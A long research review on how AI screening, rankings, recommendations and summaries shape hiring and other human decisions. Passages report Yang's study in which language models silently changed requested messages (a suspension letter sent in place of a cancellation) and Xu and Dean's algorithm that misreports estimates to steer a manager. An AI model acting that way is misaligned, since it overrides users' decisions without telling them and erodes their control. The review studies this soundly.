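Employers buy screening systems to find people they will want to hire, so it is unrealistic to assume that the system's scores are unrelated to the recruiter's values. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) examines what happens as the two sets of scores become more alike. In its model, women are a minority of the applicants, an algorithm shortlists equal numbers of men and women, and a manager without gender bias hires from the list. If the manager's scores are unrelated to the algorithm's, half of those hired are women. If the scores are identical, the equal shortlist has no effect on hiring. The algorithm lowered its threshold to add women to the list, so the manager rates those women below the other candidates and doesn't hire them.

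Parasurama and Ipeirotis then simulated the rule on nearly 800,000 applications to eight technology firms and found that it often achieved little, especially where the algorithm's scores closely followed the managers'. So someone can control who is on a shortlist without controlling who gets hired. But they also propose a more effective algorithm, which selects candidates whom the manager would probably overlook but would still rate as competitive. In their simulations, it increased the share of women among the hires with little loss of quality. Whoever makes the list can therefore regain influence by learning more about the chooser, as with the vendor that knows her ranking, although the purpose here is different.

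The model also assumes that the recruiter makes no mistakes. If she and the system are looking for the same best candidate and both make errors, a filter can help her by removing someone she would have been wrong to hire. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) gives an example with three options, A, B and C, of which A is the best. The algorithm ranks them C, A, B and passes on its top two. The human ranks them B, A, C, so she chooses A once B has been removed. Alone, the algorithm would have chosen C and the human would have chosen B.

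Using a standard model of noisy rankings, they prove that when the human and the algorithm are equally accurate and their errors are independent, a shortlist of two gives a better chance of finding the best option than either has alone. The benefit depends on that independence. If the human treats the algorithm's order as the truth and deviates from it only at random, the pair does worse than the algorithm alone, however long the list is.

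The model also ignores the time it takes to read files. Going from *k* − 1 files to *k* adds 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) to the recruiter's expected value, so the sixth file adds 0.024 and the hundredth adds 0.0001. Reading the other ninety-five files would take her about sixteen hours and add only 0.16 in total, so many recruiters would sensibly decline. The model also doesn't let her reject all five, though doing so could help her if she can get another list.

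### Field evidence from recruitment

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on micro1, a hiring platform where an AI system interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes, rates their skills and writes a report. Two of the four authors are affiliated with the company. In both experiments, recruiters drew up the shortlists themselves, but the AI system changed what they knew about the applicants. A hiring manager then interviewed the finalists and passed or failed them without knowing how each had reached the shortlist.

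For the first experiment, the platform advertised four technical jobs and received 4,323 applications. Of the applicants, 1,108 completed the AI interview. Aka and colleagues randomly divided them between recruiters who saw only the résumé and a keyword-based résumé score, and recruiters who also saw the AI report. Among the 140 finalists, 46 per cent of those chosen with the report passed the manager's interview, compared with 29 per cent of those chosen without it. The standard error of the difference was 8.5 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be from about 1 to 34 points.

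The experiment compares two ways of making a shortlist from equivalent pools. Recruiters who had the report chose people with lower résumé scores but higher skill ratings than recruiters without it did. Managers passed candidates with high skill ratings at about the same rate, near 54 per cent, whichever recruiters had selected them. So the managers applied much the same standard to both groups, and the results differed because the recruiters had sent them different candidates. The managers also benefited, because they saw more candidates they wanted.

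The second experiment put the AI interview into an ordinary hiring process for a junior software engineer. Of 34,493 applicants, 8,957 went directly to recruiters and 25,536 were first invited to the AI interview. Only a quarter of those invited completed it, and 287 met the platform's passing standard. Recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group. With no-shows counted as failures, the finalists' pass rate was 20 percentage points higher in the group with AI interviews. The standard error was 11.8 points, so this result is weaker than the first unless one accepts the paper's statistical adjustments for differences between candidates, which raise the estimate to 26 points.

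In the second experiment, the platform forwarded all 25,536 applicants to the recruiters, who could have shortlisted any of them. In practice, the recruiters ignored the 19,133 who had skipped the interview and concentrated on those who had passed it. If they had looked only at those 287, they would have been choosing from about 1 per cent of the pool, a much deeper cut than the one from a hundred applicants to five.

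Most of the people who dropped out had removed themselves by not completing the interview. Their résumé scores were only slightly lower than those of people who completed it, and observable characteristics explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in who dropped out. Five months later, 16 per cent of them listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 22 per cent of those who had completed the interview. Aka and colleagues suggest that completing it shows motivation to find a job. That is plausible, but people who have less free time or dislike AI interviews would also drop out. Aka and colleagues also cite an experiment by Avery and colleagues with roughly 3,000 applicants, in which requiring an AI-evaluated interview particularly deterred women and the most qualified applicants.

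Both micro1 experiments covered junior technical jobs, where résumés are least informative, and neither measured job performance after hiring. Aka and colleagues therefore regard their estimates as the upper end of what AI interviews can achieve.

A larger experiment changed how employers gathered information about applicants without removing any of them. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to interviews with human recruiters or AI voice agents. Human recruiters then evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire. According to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), the jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, and applicants were randomised after an initial screen. Those interviewed by AI were 12 per cent more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by humans. An earlier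 abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), also reports 18 per cent more job starts and 17 per cent higher retention after thirty days, contrary to professional recruiters' forecasts.

People made every hiring decision in this experiment, but changing an earlier stage changed how many applicants they hired. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* calls the experiment strong causal evidence about collecting information in that setting, but not about automated selection or other labour markets. The experiment also can't show how much the initial screen determined, because everyone in the comparison had already passed it.

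In the pymetrics data, 4 per cent of people who applied to ten positions received "do not recommend" for all ten. If each position had independently given this result to the average 41.8 per cent of applicants, only about 0.02 per cent would have received it every time. This comparison is rough because positions differ. One reason for the gap is that several companies sometimes used the same model. The vendor also stored applicants' game results and reused them for applications within the next 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone at several employers.

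Bommasani and colleagues then ran every applicant through every model. Each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one. But applicants would have had to submit 25 applications each for fewer than 0.1 per cent of them to be rejected everywhere, compared with 10 if the outcomes had been independent.

The filter's effect on racial groups also varied by job. Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants. These rates met the American guideline that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. When the researchers examined each position separately, as the guideline requires, they found a statistically significant shortfall for Black applicants in 10.6 per cent of the positions with enough data.

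## Ranking, recommending and describing: influence when nothing is removed

A company that distrusts shortlists could send the recruiter all hundred applications. The AI system would then remove nobody, but it could still affect her choice by sorting or summarising the applications, or by scoring or recommending applicants. If she works with a chat assistant, the course of the conversation can also change what the assistant produces next. The size of these effects depends a lot on how much she examines for herself.

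### The order of votes

The order in which people consider options can influence their decision, even when no computer is involved. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) describes how a large flying club chose its aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about those. Plott and Levine were members with their own preferences and an opportunity to shape the agenda. The order of the votes helped determine which aircraft the club chose, although members could still choose any of the remaining fleets.

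This can happen because majority preferences can form a cycle. In a hypothetical version of the club, three blocs of equal size rank three fleets.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trainers | Mixed fleet | Large aircraft |
| B | Mixed fleet | Large aircraft | Trainers |
| C | Large aircraft | Trainers | Mixed fleet |

Two of the three blocs prefer trainers to the mixed fleet, two prefer the mixed fleet to large aircraft, and two prefer large aircraft to trainers. If the club first votes between trainers and the mixed fleet, trainers win, and large aircraft then beat trainers. If it first votes between the mixed fleet and large aircraft, the mixed fleet wins and then loses to trainers. The fleet that enters last always wins, so an organiser who knows the members' preferences can get any of the three chosen.

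Members can defend themselves by voting with the next round in mind. Under the first order, bloc A can see that a win for trainers would lead to large aircraft, its last choice, so it does better to vote for the mixed fleet, which then wins both rounds. But an organiser who wants large aircraft and expects this can put the mixed fleet against large aircraft first. Bloc B will then vote for large aircraft, because a win for the mixed fleet, its favourite, would lead to trainers. Large aircraft then win both rounds.

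Theorists disagree about how much such foresight helps in general. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987), much of the earlier literature held that agenda setters have near-dictatorial influence over sincere voters and considerably less over strategic ones. But according to the article, this literature considered only one type of agenda, while Congress often uses others. If the setter can use every common type, her influence grows even over strategic voters. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who makes successive proposals and fits each to the results of earlier votes. Under a condition on preferences that holds in many policy settings, she always gets her favourite outcome, even from sophisticated voters. However, this setter also writes the proposals, so her power doesn't come from order alone.

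Plott and Levine claimed only that controlling the agenda is enough "within a range of circumstances", and they did not know how wide that range was. A single meeting also has no comparison group, so Levine and Plott (1975), the working paper behind the article, reports several series of experiments as well as the real decision.

The circle in the example can arise only in a group. A single recruiter who read all hundred files and ranked the applicants consistently would hire the same person whatever order the files came in. If order affects her choice, the cause must be something else, most likely that she doesn't read them all.

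### The order of a list

The best evidence on ranked lists comes from hotel bookings. Hotels at the top of a travel website get more clicks, but the website puts them there because people tend to like them, so ordinary data can't separate the effect of position from the effect of quality. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) uses an experiment in which Expedia showed some customers its usual ranking and others a randomly ordered one. The data cover 166,036 searches over eight months.

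In the random lists, customers were more likely to click on a hotel if it was near the top. Once they had clicked, its position had no effect on whether they booked it. In Expedia's usual ranking, position seemed to affect both steps. Ursu's explanation is that the hotels at the top of that ranking were also the better matches, so studies without random lists overestimate the effect of position.

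Ursu then asked why position affects clicks. Customers might assume that hotels near the top are better, or they might find it tiresome to look further down. Expedia sometimes placed an advertisement for an unnamed, discounted hotel at a fixed point in the list, which pushed the hotels below it down one place for reasons unrelated to their quality. Customers clicked on those hotels less often when the advertisement was there. Ursu concludes that rankings influence customers by changing the effort of searching, not what they expect or value.

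The effect of one position is modest. *The Power of Rankings*, as published in 2018, puts it at $1.92 on average, down from $2.64 in the dissertation, where bookings cost roughly $140. Earlier studies that didn't use randomly ordered lists had produced estimates as high as $35. The effect also varies by hotel. Greminger (2022) reanalysed Expedia's experimental rankings and found that position matters more for cheaper and more desirable hotels. A website therefore gains more bookings by moving up a hotel that people would like anyway than by moving up a poor one.

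Such influence can benefit the chooser. Ursu's dissertation simulates a list that ranks hotels by how much each customer would probably value them. In the simulation, customers gained an average of $28.69, at least 40 per cent of it from easier searching. Expedia's bookings and revenue also rose.

If recruiters behave like Expedia's customers, order matters little when a recruiter has five files and reads them all, but much more when she has a hundred and opens only the first ten. The ranking then acts as a filter, even though the software has removed nobody. Hiring differs from booking a hotel, where prices and star ratings are easy to compare. A recruiter may read a mediocre file more generously if she knows that the system ranked it first, in which case its position also serves as a recommendation.

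### Recommendations and scores

A recommendation affects how the chooser compares options she has already seen. She may follow it because she thinks the system has information she lacks, because checking takes time, or because she has no strong preference.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 528 people in the United States. In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the version of the experiment. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two people from one racial group and one from the other.

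Participants had no advice in the first round. In the other three, they saw simulated AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or strongly biased. Wilson and colleagues based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked similar résumés, and also tested the same amount of bias in the opposite direction. With strong bias, the simulated AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager, were as follows.

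| Advice | How often the advice favoured white candidates | How often participants picked mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | No advice | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Strong bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Strong bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

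Participants' choices closely matched the advice when its bias was moderate and were slightly less biased than the advice when its bias was strong. The pattern was similar for low-status jobs, where participants selected mostly white candidates 85 per cent of the time when the advice strongly favoured white candidates and 14 per cent of the time when it was strongly biased the other way. All the comparisons involving strong bias were statistically significant, but three of those involving moderate bias were not.

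The experiment's design helps explain these very large effects. The four serious candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the advice to break a tie. With strong bias, they also had to pick three people when the software had recommended two, so accepting both recommendations gave them a majority from the favoured group. The software never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment can't show whether people would follow obviously bad advice. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier research by Cao and Huang in which people over-relied on AI less often when the task was easy.

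Participants may also have been less careful than working recruiters. They picked the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 rounds, and the researchers excluded those rounds. Participants who reported hiring experience didn't behave noticeably differently, but nobody in the experiment had to work with the people they picked.

Still, recruiters often have to choose between candidates who are hard to tell apart, especially near the top of a list. Preferring one of two equally good applicants may not hurt the employer. But if thousands of recruiters use the same software to make these choices, applicants from one group can lose many interviews.

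Participants' opinions of the advice also made surprisingly little difference. People who rated it as poor were still 44.6 per cent less likely to pick mostly white candidates for high-status jobs when it strongly favoured non-white candidates than when they had no advice. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so it needs to be repeated. If the result is confirmed, a recruiter's statement that she doesn't take the scores seriously is weak evidence that they don't affect her.

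### Summaries and other descriptions

A description determines what the chooser knows about an option before she compares it with the others. It has the most influence when she doesn't go back to the original. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that the hiring managers who get his AI summaries rarely go back to the originals.

In the field experiments on hiring described earlier, AI-written interview reports changed which finalists recruiters picked, and AI-led interviews caused recruiters to make more job offers.

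Neither result measures the effect of wording alone. Aka and colleagues' report contained new information about applicants' skills, and recruiters should change their minds when they learn something new. Jabarian and Henkel's applicants may have answered an AI interviewer differently, so the recruiters were perhaps judging better interviews as well as different records of them. A cleaner test would give recruiters two accurate summaries of the same interview that differ in emphasis.

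Public consultations, which benjosaur uses as an example, show why emphasis matters. The UK government has built a tool called Consult to sort the responses by theme. In 2025 the government reported a trial on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, such as lip fillers. The software proposed themes, officials checked and revised them, and the software then sorted more than 2,000 responses into them. The government's evaluation found the results nearly identical to those of officials who did the work by hand.

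That is reassuring about the software's accuracy, and the officials' check on the themes is a real safeguard. But software that labels most responses as officials would can still give a different overall picture. Imagine 2,000 responses, of which officials would label 520 as mainly about cost and 480 as mainly about safety. The software's labels match theirs on 95 per cent of all responses. If the hundred mismatches all move responses from cost to safety, the minister reads that more people were worried about safety (580) than about cost (420), the reverse of what officials would have found. If fifty move in each direction, the totals don't change. An evaluation therefore needs to report the direction of the mismatches as well as their number.

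Even a reversed order might not affect the policy. The minister may have already made up her mind, or she may read a sample of the responses herself. To measure the effect on her decision, researchers would have to give comparable officials different summaries of the same consultation and see what they recommend. Comparing the software's labels with human readers' labels doesn't measure that effect.

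Language models have consistent preferences on some subjects. *BiasLab* (2026) tested them on contested workplace questions and found such preferences on remote work, the structure of the working week, employment gaps and the use of AI in hiring. The models often rejected one side more strongly than they endorsed the other. All of them favoured AI-assisted hiring, so an employer shouldn't rely on a language model's assessment when deciding whether to buy a screening tool.

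*BiasLab* measured what the models wrote, not how managers reacted to it. A manager who knows the subject may discount a slanted answer, while one who asked because she had no view may adopt it. Some evidence suggests that slanted text affects the people who use it. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) cites earlier research in which writing assistants with a built-in opinion changed both what people wrote and what they thought afterwards.

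### The course of a conversation

A ranking system handles each search separately, but a chat assistant's answer also depends on earlier messages in the conversation. If someone spends an hour explaining why she wants to expand her business and then decides to close it, the assistant may help her differently than it would in a new conversation. The earlier messages affect her choice by changing the draft, plan or advice she receives.

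Yang had six language models discuss with a simulated executive, over ten rounds, whether the executive had been right to remove an employee called Alex. The executive then reversed course and asked for a message either offering Alex the job back or announcing a search for someone else. Five of the models also received these requests with no earlier conversation, and they wrote all 130 messages. After the conversations, the six models wrote only 197 of 270. The counts ranged from 4 of 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 45 of 45 for GPT-5.5.

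Of the 197 messages, 71 contained changes that the executive hadn't requested. Most of these changes softened the message, for example with an apology, without altering the decision. In another test, a simulated founder decided during the conversation to keep his company private and asked for an email to the board. Only 9 of 90 responses contained an email announcing that decision. Another 45 contained no email, and 36 contained one that announced something else, such as a pause before going public.

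These tests show that a conversation can change what a model presents to a person. Yang studied the effect on people in an experiment with 360 adults in the United States. Each managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a start-up and worked with an assistant on a letter recommending it to other investors. The assistant's replies came from a script, not a live model. Later in the story, a major investor pulled out. All participants then chose to withdraw completely and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling the investment.

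For one group, the assistant wrote the cancellation letter, and 53 of 60 people sent it. For another group, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and didn't point out the change. Of those 60 people, 45 sent the suspension letter, 7 sent a cancellation and 8 sent nothing. They could still cancel, because any participant who objected to the substance of the letter got a corrected version.

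Some of them may have changed their minds. Even in the group that got the right letter, 26 of 60 people said at the end that they would prefer to suspend the investment. So did 34 of the 45 who sent the suspension letter. The letter may have persuaded those 34, or they may have reached that view anyway. The other 11 said they still wanted to cancel, which is clearer evidence that the letter changed what they did. But Yang asked about their intentions only afterwards, so even these 11 may have understood the letter when they sent it.

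In three further groups, the assistant openly questioned the decision before writing anything. Between 47 and 60 per cent of these participants sent a letter, compared with 88 per cent in the group whose assistant complied, but every letter sent was a cancellation. Open disagreement made people hesitate, but when the assistant silently made a change, most people carried out a different decision.

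The human experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the conversation, since every participant had the same one. A substituted letter might well have worked on people who had never talked to the assistant. Yang did compare an assistant that cited the participant's earlier reasons with one that challenged the decision without mentioning them. The share who sent a letter was 8 percentage points lower when the assistant cited the reasons, but the margin of error ran from 25 points lower to 9 points higher.

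### The dispute about nudges

Research on choice architecture gives reason to doubt that small changes in presentation usually have large effects. Behavioural scientists have run hundreds of tests of "nudges", such as defaults, reminders and reordered menus, which aim to change behaviour without removing options. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies and estimated an average effect of about 0.43 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to medium. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data that year, correcting for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results. They estimated an average effect of about 0.04 standard deviations and could not rule out zero.

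If the correction is right, someone who knows only that a system uses a nudge should not expect it to do much. Some kinds of nudge may still work, because Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied a good deal. If one nudge in ten had an effect of 0.4 and the rest had none, for example, the average would be only 0.04. Resolving the dispute therefore wouldn't show whether a particular ranking or summary changes decisions, and most of the studies in it did not involve AI.

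This criticism applies to some of the experiments on AI and rankings more than others. Expedia's experiment was very large, and its main result, an effect on clicks but none on bookings after a click, is not one that someone looking for a dramatic finding would want. Yang registered the design and the rules for excluding individual participants before collecting data, but later excluded 125 people who took part during a period of technical problems. Including them hardly changes the results. Yang's experiment and the one by Wilson and colleagues both used artificial tasks, and independent teams would need to repeat them before anyone relied on the exact numbers.

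Other results are less consistent. Wilson and colleagues note that earlier studies found conflicting evidence on whether people amplify or correct an AI system's biases. Yang cites an analysis of many persuasion experiments that found large differences in how well language models change people's minds. If the effect depends on the task, results should vary. A recruiter with strong views and plenty of time has more reason and more opportunity to ignore a recommendation than a participant with four minutes and four equally good résumés.

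### Whether people notice

In *Invisible Influence*, Susser (2019) argues that people rarely notice this kind of influence. He uses an example from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term "nudge". In a cafeteria, customers are more likely to take food at eye level than food above or below it. Susser asks what would happen if the cafeteria rearranged itself for each person who walked in. Websites and apps can do this using data about each user, and they can keep changing the arrangement.

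His other premise, from the philosophy of technology, is that people stop noticing tools they are used to. In Martin Heidegger's example, someone who is good at using a hammer pays attention to the nail, and thinks about the hammer only if it breaks. The designer Don Norman later urged engineers to make computers equally unobtrusive. People who search, shop or hire through familiar software also pay attention to the results and forget the software that arranged them. Susser concludes that they are especially easy to manipulate, because he defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions.

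One of his examples is the map in Uber's app for drivers. It used to mark areas of high demand with colours and exact price premiums. In October 2015 Uber kept the colours and removed the figures. Drivers could still drive wherever they liked, but they had learned to go where the map was red, and the new map could still attract them there without showing them what they would earn.

Susser's argument is conceptual, but some later evidence fits it. In Yang's study, people who received the substituted letter were no more likely to think the assistant had tried to change their minds than people who received the letter they had requested. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a Brookings commentary by the team that ran *No Thoughts Just AI*, similarly concludes that people can't adequately identify AI biases that enter their decisions. Participants in that study had little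 chance to do so, however. Each saw only three sets of recommendations, one of them balanced, and a racial pattern would be hard to recognise in so few.

A system can influence people even when they notice what it is doing. An Expedia customer may know that the website chose the order and still not want to scroll through fifty hotels. Explaining the ranking to her would not make the scrolling quicker. The people whose assistant openly questioned their decision noticed the challenge, yet fewer of them sent a letter.

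Familiarity can also weaken an influence. Benjosaur points out that apps such as LinkedIn constantly tell people to congratulate someone, and that most users are so used to these prompts that they ignore them. Susser would instead expect a familiar prompt to influence people without their noticing. Both can be true of different features. People can ignore a sentence that tells them what to do, but the order of a list is harder to ignore because they have to start reading somewhere.

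A recruiter may also know that she is using an AI system and still not see how it influences her. Suppose she knows that the system wrote the summary that calls one applicant a natural leader. She would have to read the interview transcript to learn that an equally accurate summary could have called him impatient with colleagues.

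## What the final decision can take back

A recruiter who distrusts an AI system's shortlist can reject the whole list, ask for another, look for candidates herself, or get the criteria changed before the next vacancy. These actions limit the system's power to different degrees, and most take more time and information than picking from the list.

### What a chooser can do

| What she does | What it changes | What she needs |
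|---|---|---|
| Picks from the list | Which of the listed candidates gets the job | Time to read the files and the expertise to judge them |
| Rejects the whole list | Whether anyone on it gets the job | An acceptable outside option |
| Asks for another list | Which candidates she sees next | Time to wait and a system that will supply one |
| Searches elsewhere | Who is in the option set | A way to find people the system left out |
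| Changes the criteria | Who reaches her in later rounds | Records of past selections and control over the settings |

None of these powers is worth much if her employer penalises her for disagreeing with the system.

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) lists similar conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from debates about autonomous weapons. People must have enough information and time to choose, and they must be able to reject or alter the system's output. Their changes must also take effect. If a physician disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion, for example, the tool must let her revise it and then use her revision. These conditions mostly concern how someone responds to an output. A recruiter could have all this control over her five files and still not know about a sixth person she would have preferred.

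She has the same difficulty when she considers rejecting a list. Five mediocre candidates could mean that the filter is bad or that few good people applied, and she can't tell which from the list alone. Reading a random sample of the rejected files can help. Suppose 19 of the 95 rejected applicants are better, in her view, than anyone on the list. If she reads ten rejected files at random, which takes 100 minutes, she has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 19. If she finds one, she will know that the filter is discarding people she wants.

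Changing the criteria has the longest-lasting effect. If the recruiter learns that the system marks people down for career breaks and gets that rule removed, applicants with career breaks can reach her in every later round. But the change comes too late for anyone the rule has already excluded, unless the company runs the filter again. She also has to notice the pattern, which is hard from shortlists alone, and somebody with access to the settings has to agree.

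### Accepting or refusing a proposal

Economists have studied how much the power to refuse is worth on its own. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) model an agency that proposes a budget to voters who can only accept or refuse it. The agency wants the largest budget it can get and knows what the voters want. If the voters refuse, they get their outside option, a level of spending that the law fixes in advance, such as zero or the previous year's budget.

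Imagine a voter who wants her school district to spend $10 million and dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. If a refusal would leave the schools with $8 million, she will accept any budget up to $12 million. If it would leave them with $4 million, she will accept up to $16 million. If it would close the schools, she will accept up to $20 million. The agency proposes the highest figure she will accept, and she votes for it. The agency can gain from making a proposal unless a refusal would leave the schools with $10 million or more.

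Romer and Rosenthal prove a similar result for many voters. They assume that each voter has one ideal level of spending and likes other levels less the further they are from it. If the fall-back is already below the median voter's ideal, lowering it further never reduces the budget that the agency can get voters to approve. They write, "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat".

They also describe a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would give the same best size for the new bridge whatever the condition of the old one, as long as replacing it was worthwhile. But if the department controls the proposal, it can get a more expensive bridge approved when the old one is worse.

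Voters can be better off when the agency may raise some tax without asking them, because some funding then remains if they refuse the rest. They have less power when they can refuse the whole tax but doing so would leave the agency with no funding.

Before 1987, an Oregon school district whose voters refused its proposed budget often had to fall back on a very low budget, or on none. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" let the district spend at least as much as in the previous year, without adjusting for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, find that this sharply limited districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fall-back. Voters could refuse a budget throughout, but this right gave them more power once refusal no longer risked such a deep cut in school funding.

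The original model assumes a single vote with no rival proposals, voters who understand the proposal, and an agency that knows exactly what they will accept. Lupia (1992) instead models voters who know the status quo better than the proposed alternative and are unsure what the proposer wants, although credible endorsements can inform them. Like these voters, a recruiter often knows how an unfilled post affects her team, but not how good the listed candidates are or whether the vendor had a reason to include them.

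### Refusing a shortlist

The same reasoning applies to the company with a hundred applicants. In the earlier model, a vendor that knew the recruiter's ranking could hold her expected result down to about 0.52, but the model assumed she would always hire someone from the list.

Suppose instead that she rejects any list whose best candidate is below 0.9 on her scale, and the vendor knows this. About ten of the hundred applicants meet that standard. The vendor offers the one with the highest system score, along with four people she likes less. Her score for the hire is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.9 and 1, so it averages 0.95. The hire's average system score falls from 0.99 to 0.90, because the vendor is now choosing the best of about ten people instead of nearly a hundred.

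If *t* is the lowest value she accepts, her expected result is (1 + *t*)/2. The expected system score is about 1 − 1/(101(1 − *t*)), as long as someone almost always qualifies.

| Lowest value she accepts | Average number who qualify | Her expected value | Expected system score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 100 | 0.520 | 0.990 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 0.750 | 0.980 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 0.900 | 0.950 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.950 | 0.901 |
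| 0.95 | 5 | 0.975 | 0.808 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.582 |

Even a low minimum helps her a great deal. She gains 0.23 by refusing anyone below 0.5, while the vendor loses only 0.01. A very high minimum is risky, because at 0.99 nobody qualifies 37 per cent of the time. The averages in the last two rows of the table cover only the cases in which somebody qualifies.

Even with a minimum of 0.9, the vendor selects among roughly ten people she would accept. Another vendor with unrelated scores would usually get a different one of them hired. Her threat to reject the list protects her from a bad hire but has little effect on which good candidate gets the job.

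The vendor also has to believe the threat. If the post would stay empty after a rejection, and she would rather hire someone worth 0.6 than nobody, she is unlikely to turn that person down. The minimum she can insist on therefore depends on what she could do after a rejection. Suppose she could open five of the hundred files at random and hire the best of those applicants, who would be worth 0.83 on average. Ignoring the fifty minutes this would take, she should refuse anyone below 0.83. A vendor that knows this has to offer someone better, so she can expect a hire worth about 0.92, with an expected system score of 0.94. Being able to open the random files raises her result from 0.52 to 0.92, even though she never opens them. If the company deletes rejected applications or needs someone by Friday, she loses much of this advantage.

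Asking for another list helps the recruiter if the vendor doesn't know her minimum. The vendor might start with its favourite and move down its ranking one name at a time as she refuses. It would need ten lists on average to reach someone worth at least 0.9 to her, the same person it would have offered first if it had known her minimum. At one list a day, that takes two working weeks. A recruiter with a deadline may settle for less, and a vendor that knows the deadline can exploit it.

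Most vendors probably have no favourite. If their lists are unrelated to the recruiter's preferences, asking for another list only extends her search. Each list of five names then has a 41 per cent chance of including someone worth at least 0.9, so she will usually find one within two or three lists.

### The right to decide and control of the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, for example, but often have little control over it. The board may in turn depend on the executives, who often approve whatever the divisions propose.

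In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects that all look alike until someone investigates. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns it with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks her favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only he is informed, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average. The number *α* is at most 1 and measures how well their interests match. She accepts his recommendation, because a project chosen blindly could be very bad. If neither is informed, they do nothing. Before the cost of investigating, she can therefore expect

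*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

Suppose a recruiter knows enough to form her own view on 20 per cent of vacancies, and a screening system has a useful recommendation for 90 per cent. Her best choice is worth 100, and *α* is 0.6. The system's recommendation settles 72 per cent of the vacancies (0.8 × 0.9), although she can overrule it every time. Her expected result is 20 + 43.2 = 63.2. If their interests matched perfectly (*α* = 1), her expected result would rise to 92, but the system's recommendations would still settle 72 per cent of the vacancies.

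On this account, a superior can have good reason to approve recommendations without checking them, since she might do worse alone. But she has real authority only when she is informed. If she has investigated and agrees with the recommendation, the decision is as much hers as if she had overruled it. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of who controls a decision.

Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that shift real authority to subordinates. A superior who supervises too many people has less time to investigate each proposal, and an urgent decision leaves no time to investigate. In one of their examples, the external examiner of a thesis gets involved only when the finished document arrives, and usually has to accept it. A recruiter is in a similar position if she first sees an application process when the five names reach her.

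A subordinate may also withhold information that would help the superior investigate. In the model, he does this when their interests differ so much that he would be worse off if she were well informed. A vendor that wants employers to accept its lists could have the same reason for making rejected applications hard to search.

One reason Aghion and Tirole give for leaving subordinates alone is that people put less effort into proposals when they expect to be overruled. The comparison with software is limited here, because an AI system doesn't lose motivation in this way. An employer can therefore check its recommendations without that drawback, although the people who configure it might still lose interest if recruiters ignored the results.

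### The limits of a recommendation

A recommendation can influence a person with formal authority only as far as she is willing to follow it. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, study an algorithm that chooses its recommendations to produce a particular decision, even if this means misreporting its estimate. In one of their examples, an applicant has an 80 per cent chance of repaying a loan, but the loan manager is too cautious and would treat a reported 80 per cent as 67 per cent. The algorithm therefore reports 94 per cent, and he makes the decision that suits an 80 per cent chance.

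The method works when, and only when, some recommendation would lead the human to the decision the algorithm aims at. For example, if a judge never gives less than five years for a certain crime, no risk score will lead that judge to give three. The recruiter who refuses anyone below 0.9 sets the same kind of limit.

Within that range, however, the algorithm can have complete control. Xu and Dean show that, under fairly general assumptions, it can use a person's past decisions to learn how she responds, even if all its earlier recommendations were honest. A person who will consider almost anything is therefore easy to steer, even if she is free to refuse.

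The loan manager can respond if he realises that the algorithm is exaggerating. He might work out that 94 means 80 and go back to his cautious decision. If the algorithm then exaggerates more and he discounts more, its figures become less and less informative. When both sides anticipate each other, the algorithm gives only a rough indication, such as a range that contains the right answer. The manager regains some control but loses information he could have used. The model also assumes that he knows nothing the algorithm doesn't, and a manager who has met the applicant would be harder to steer.

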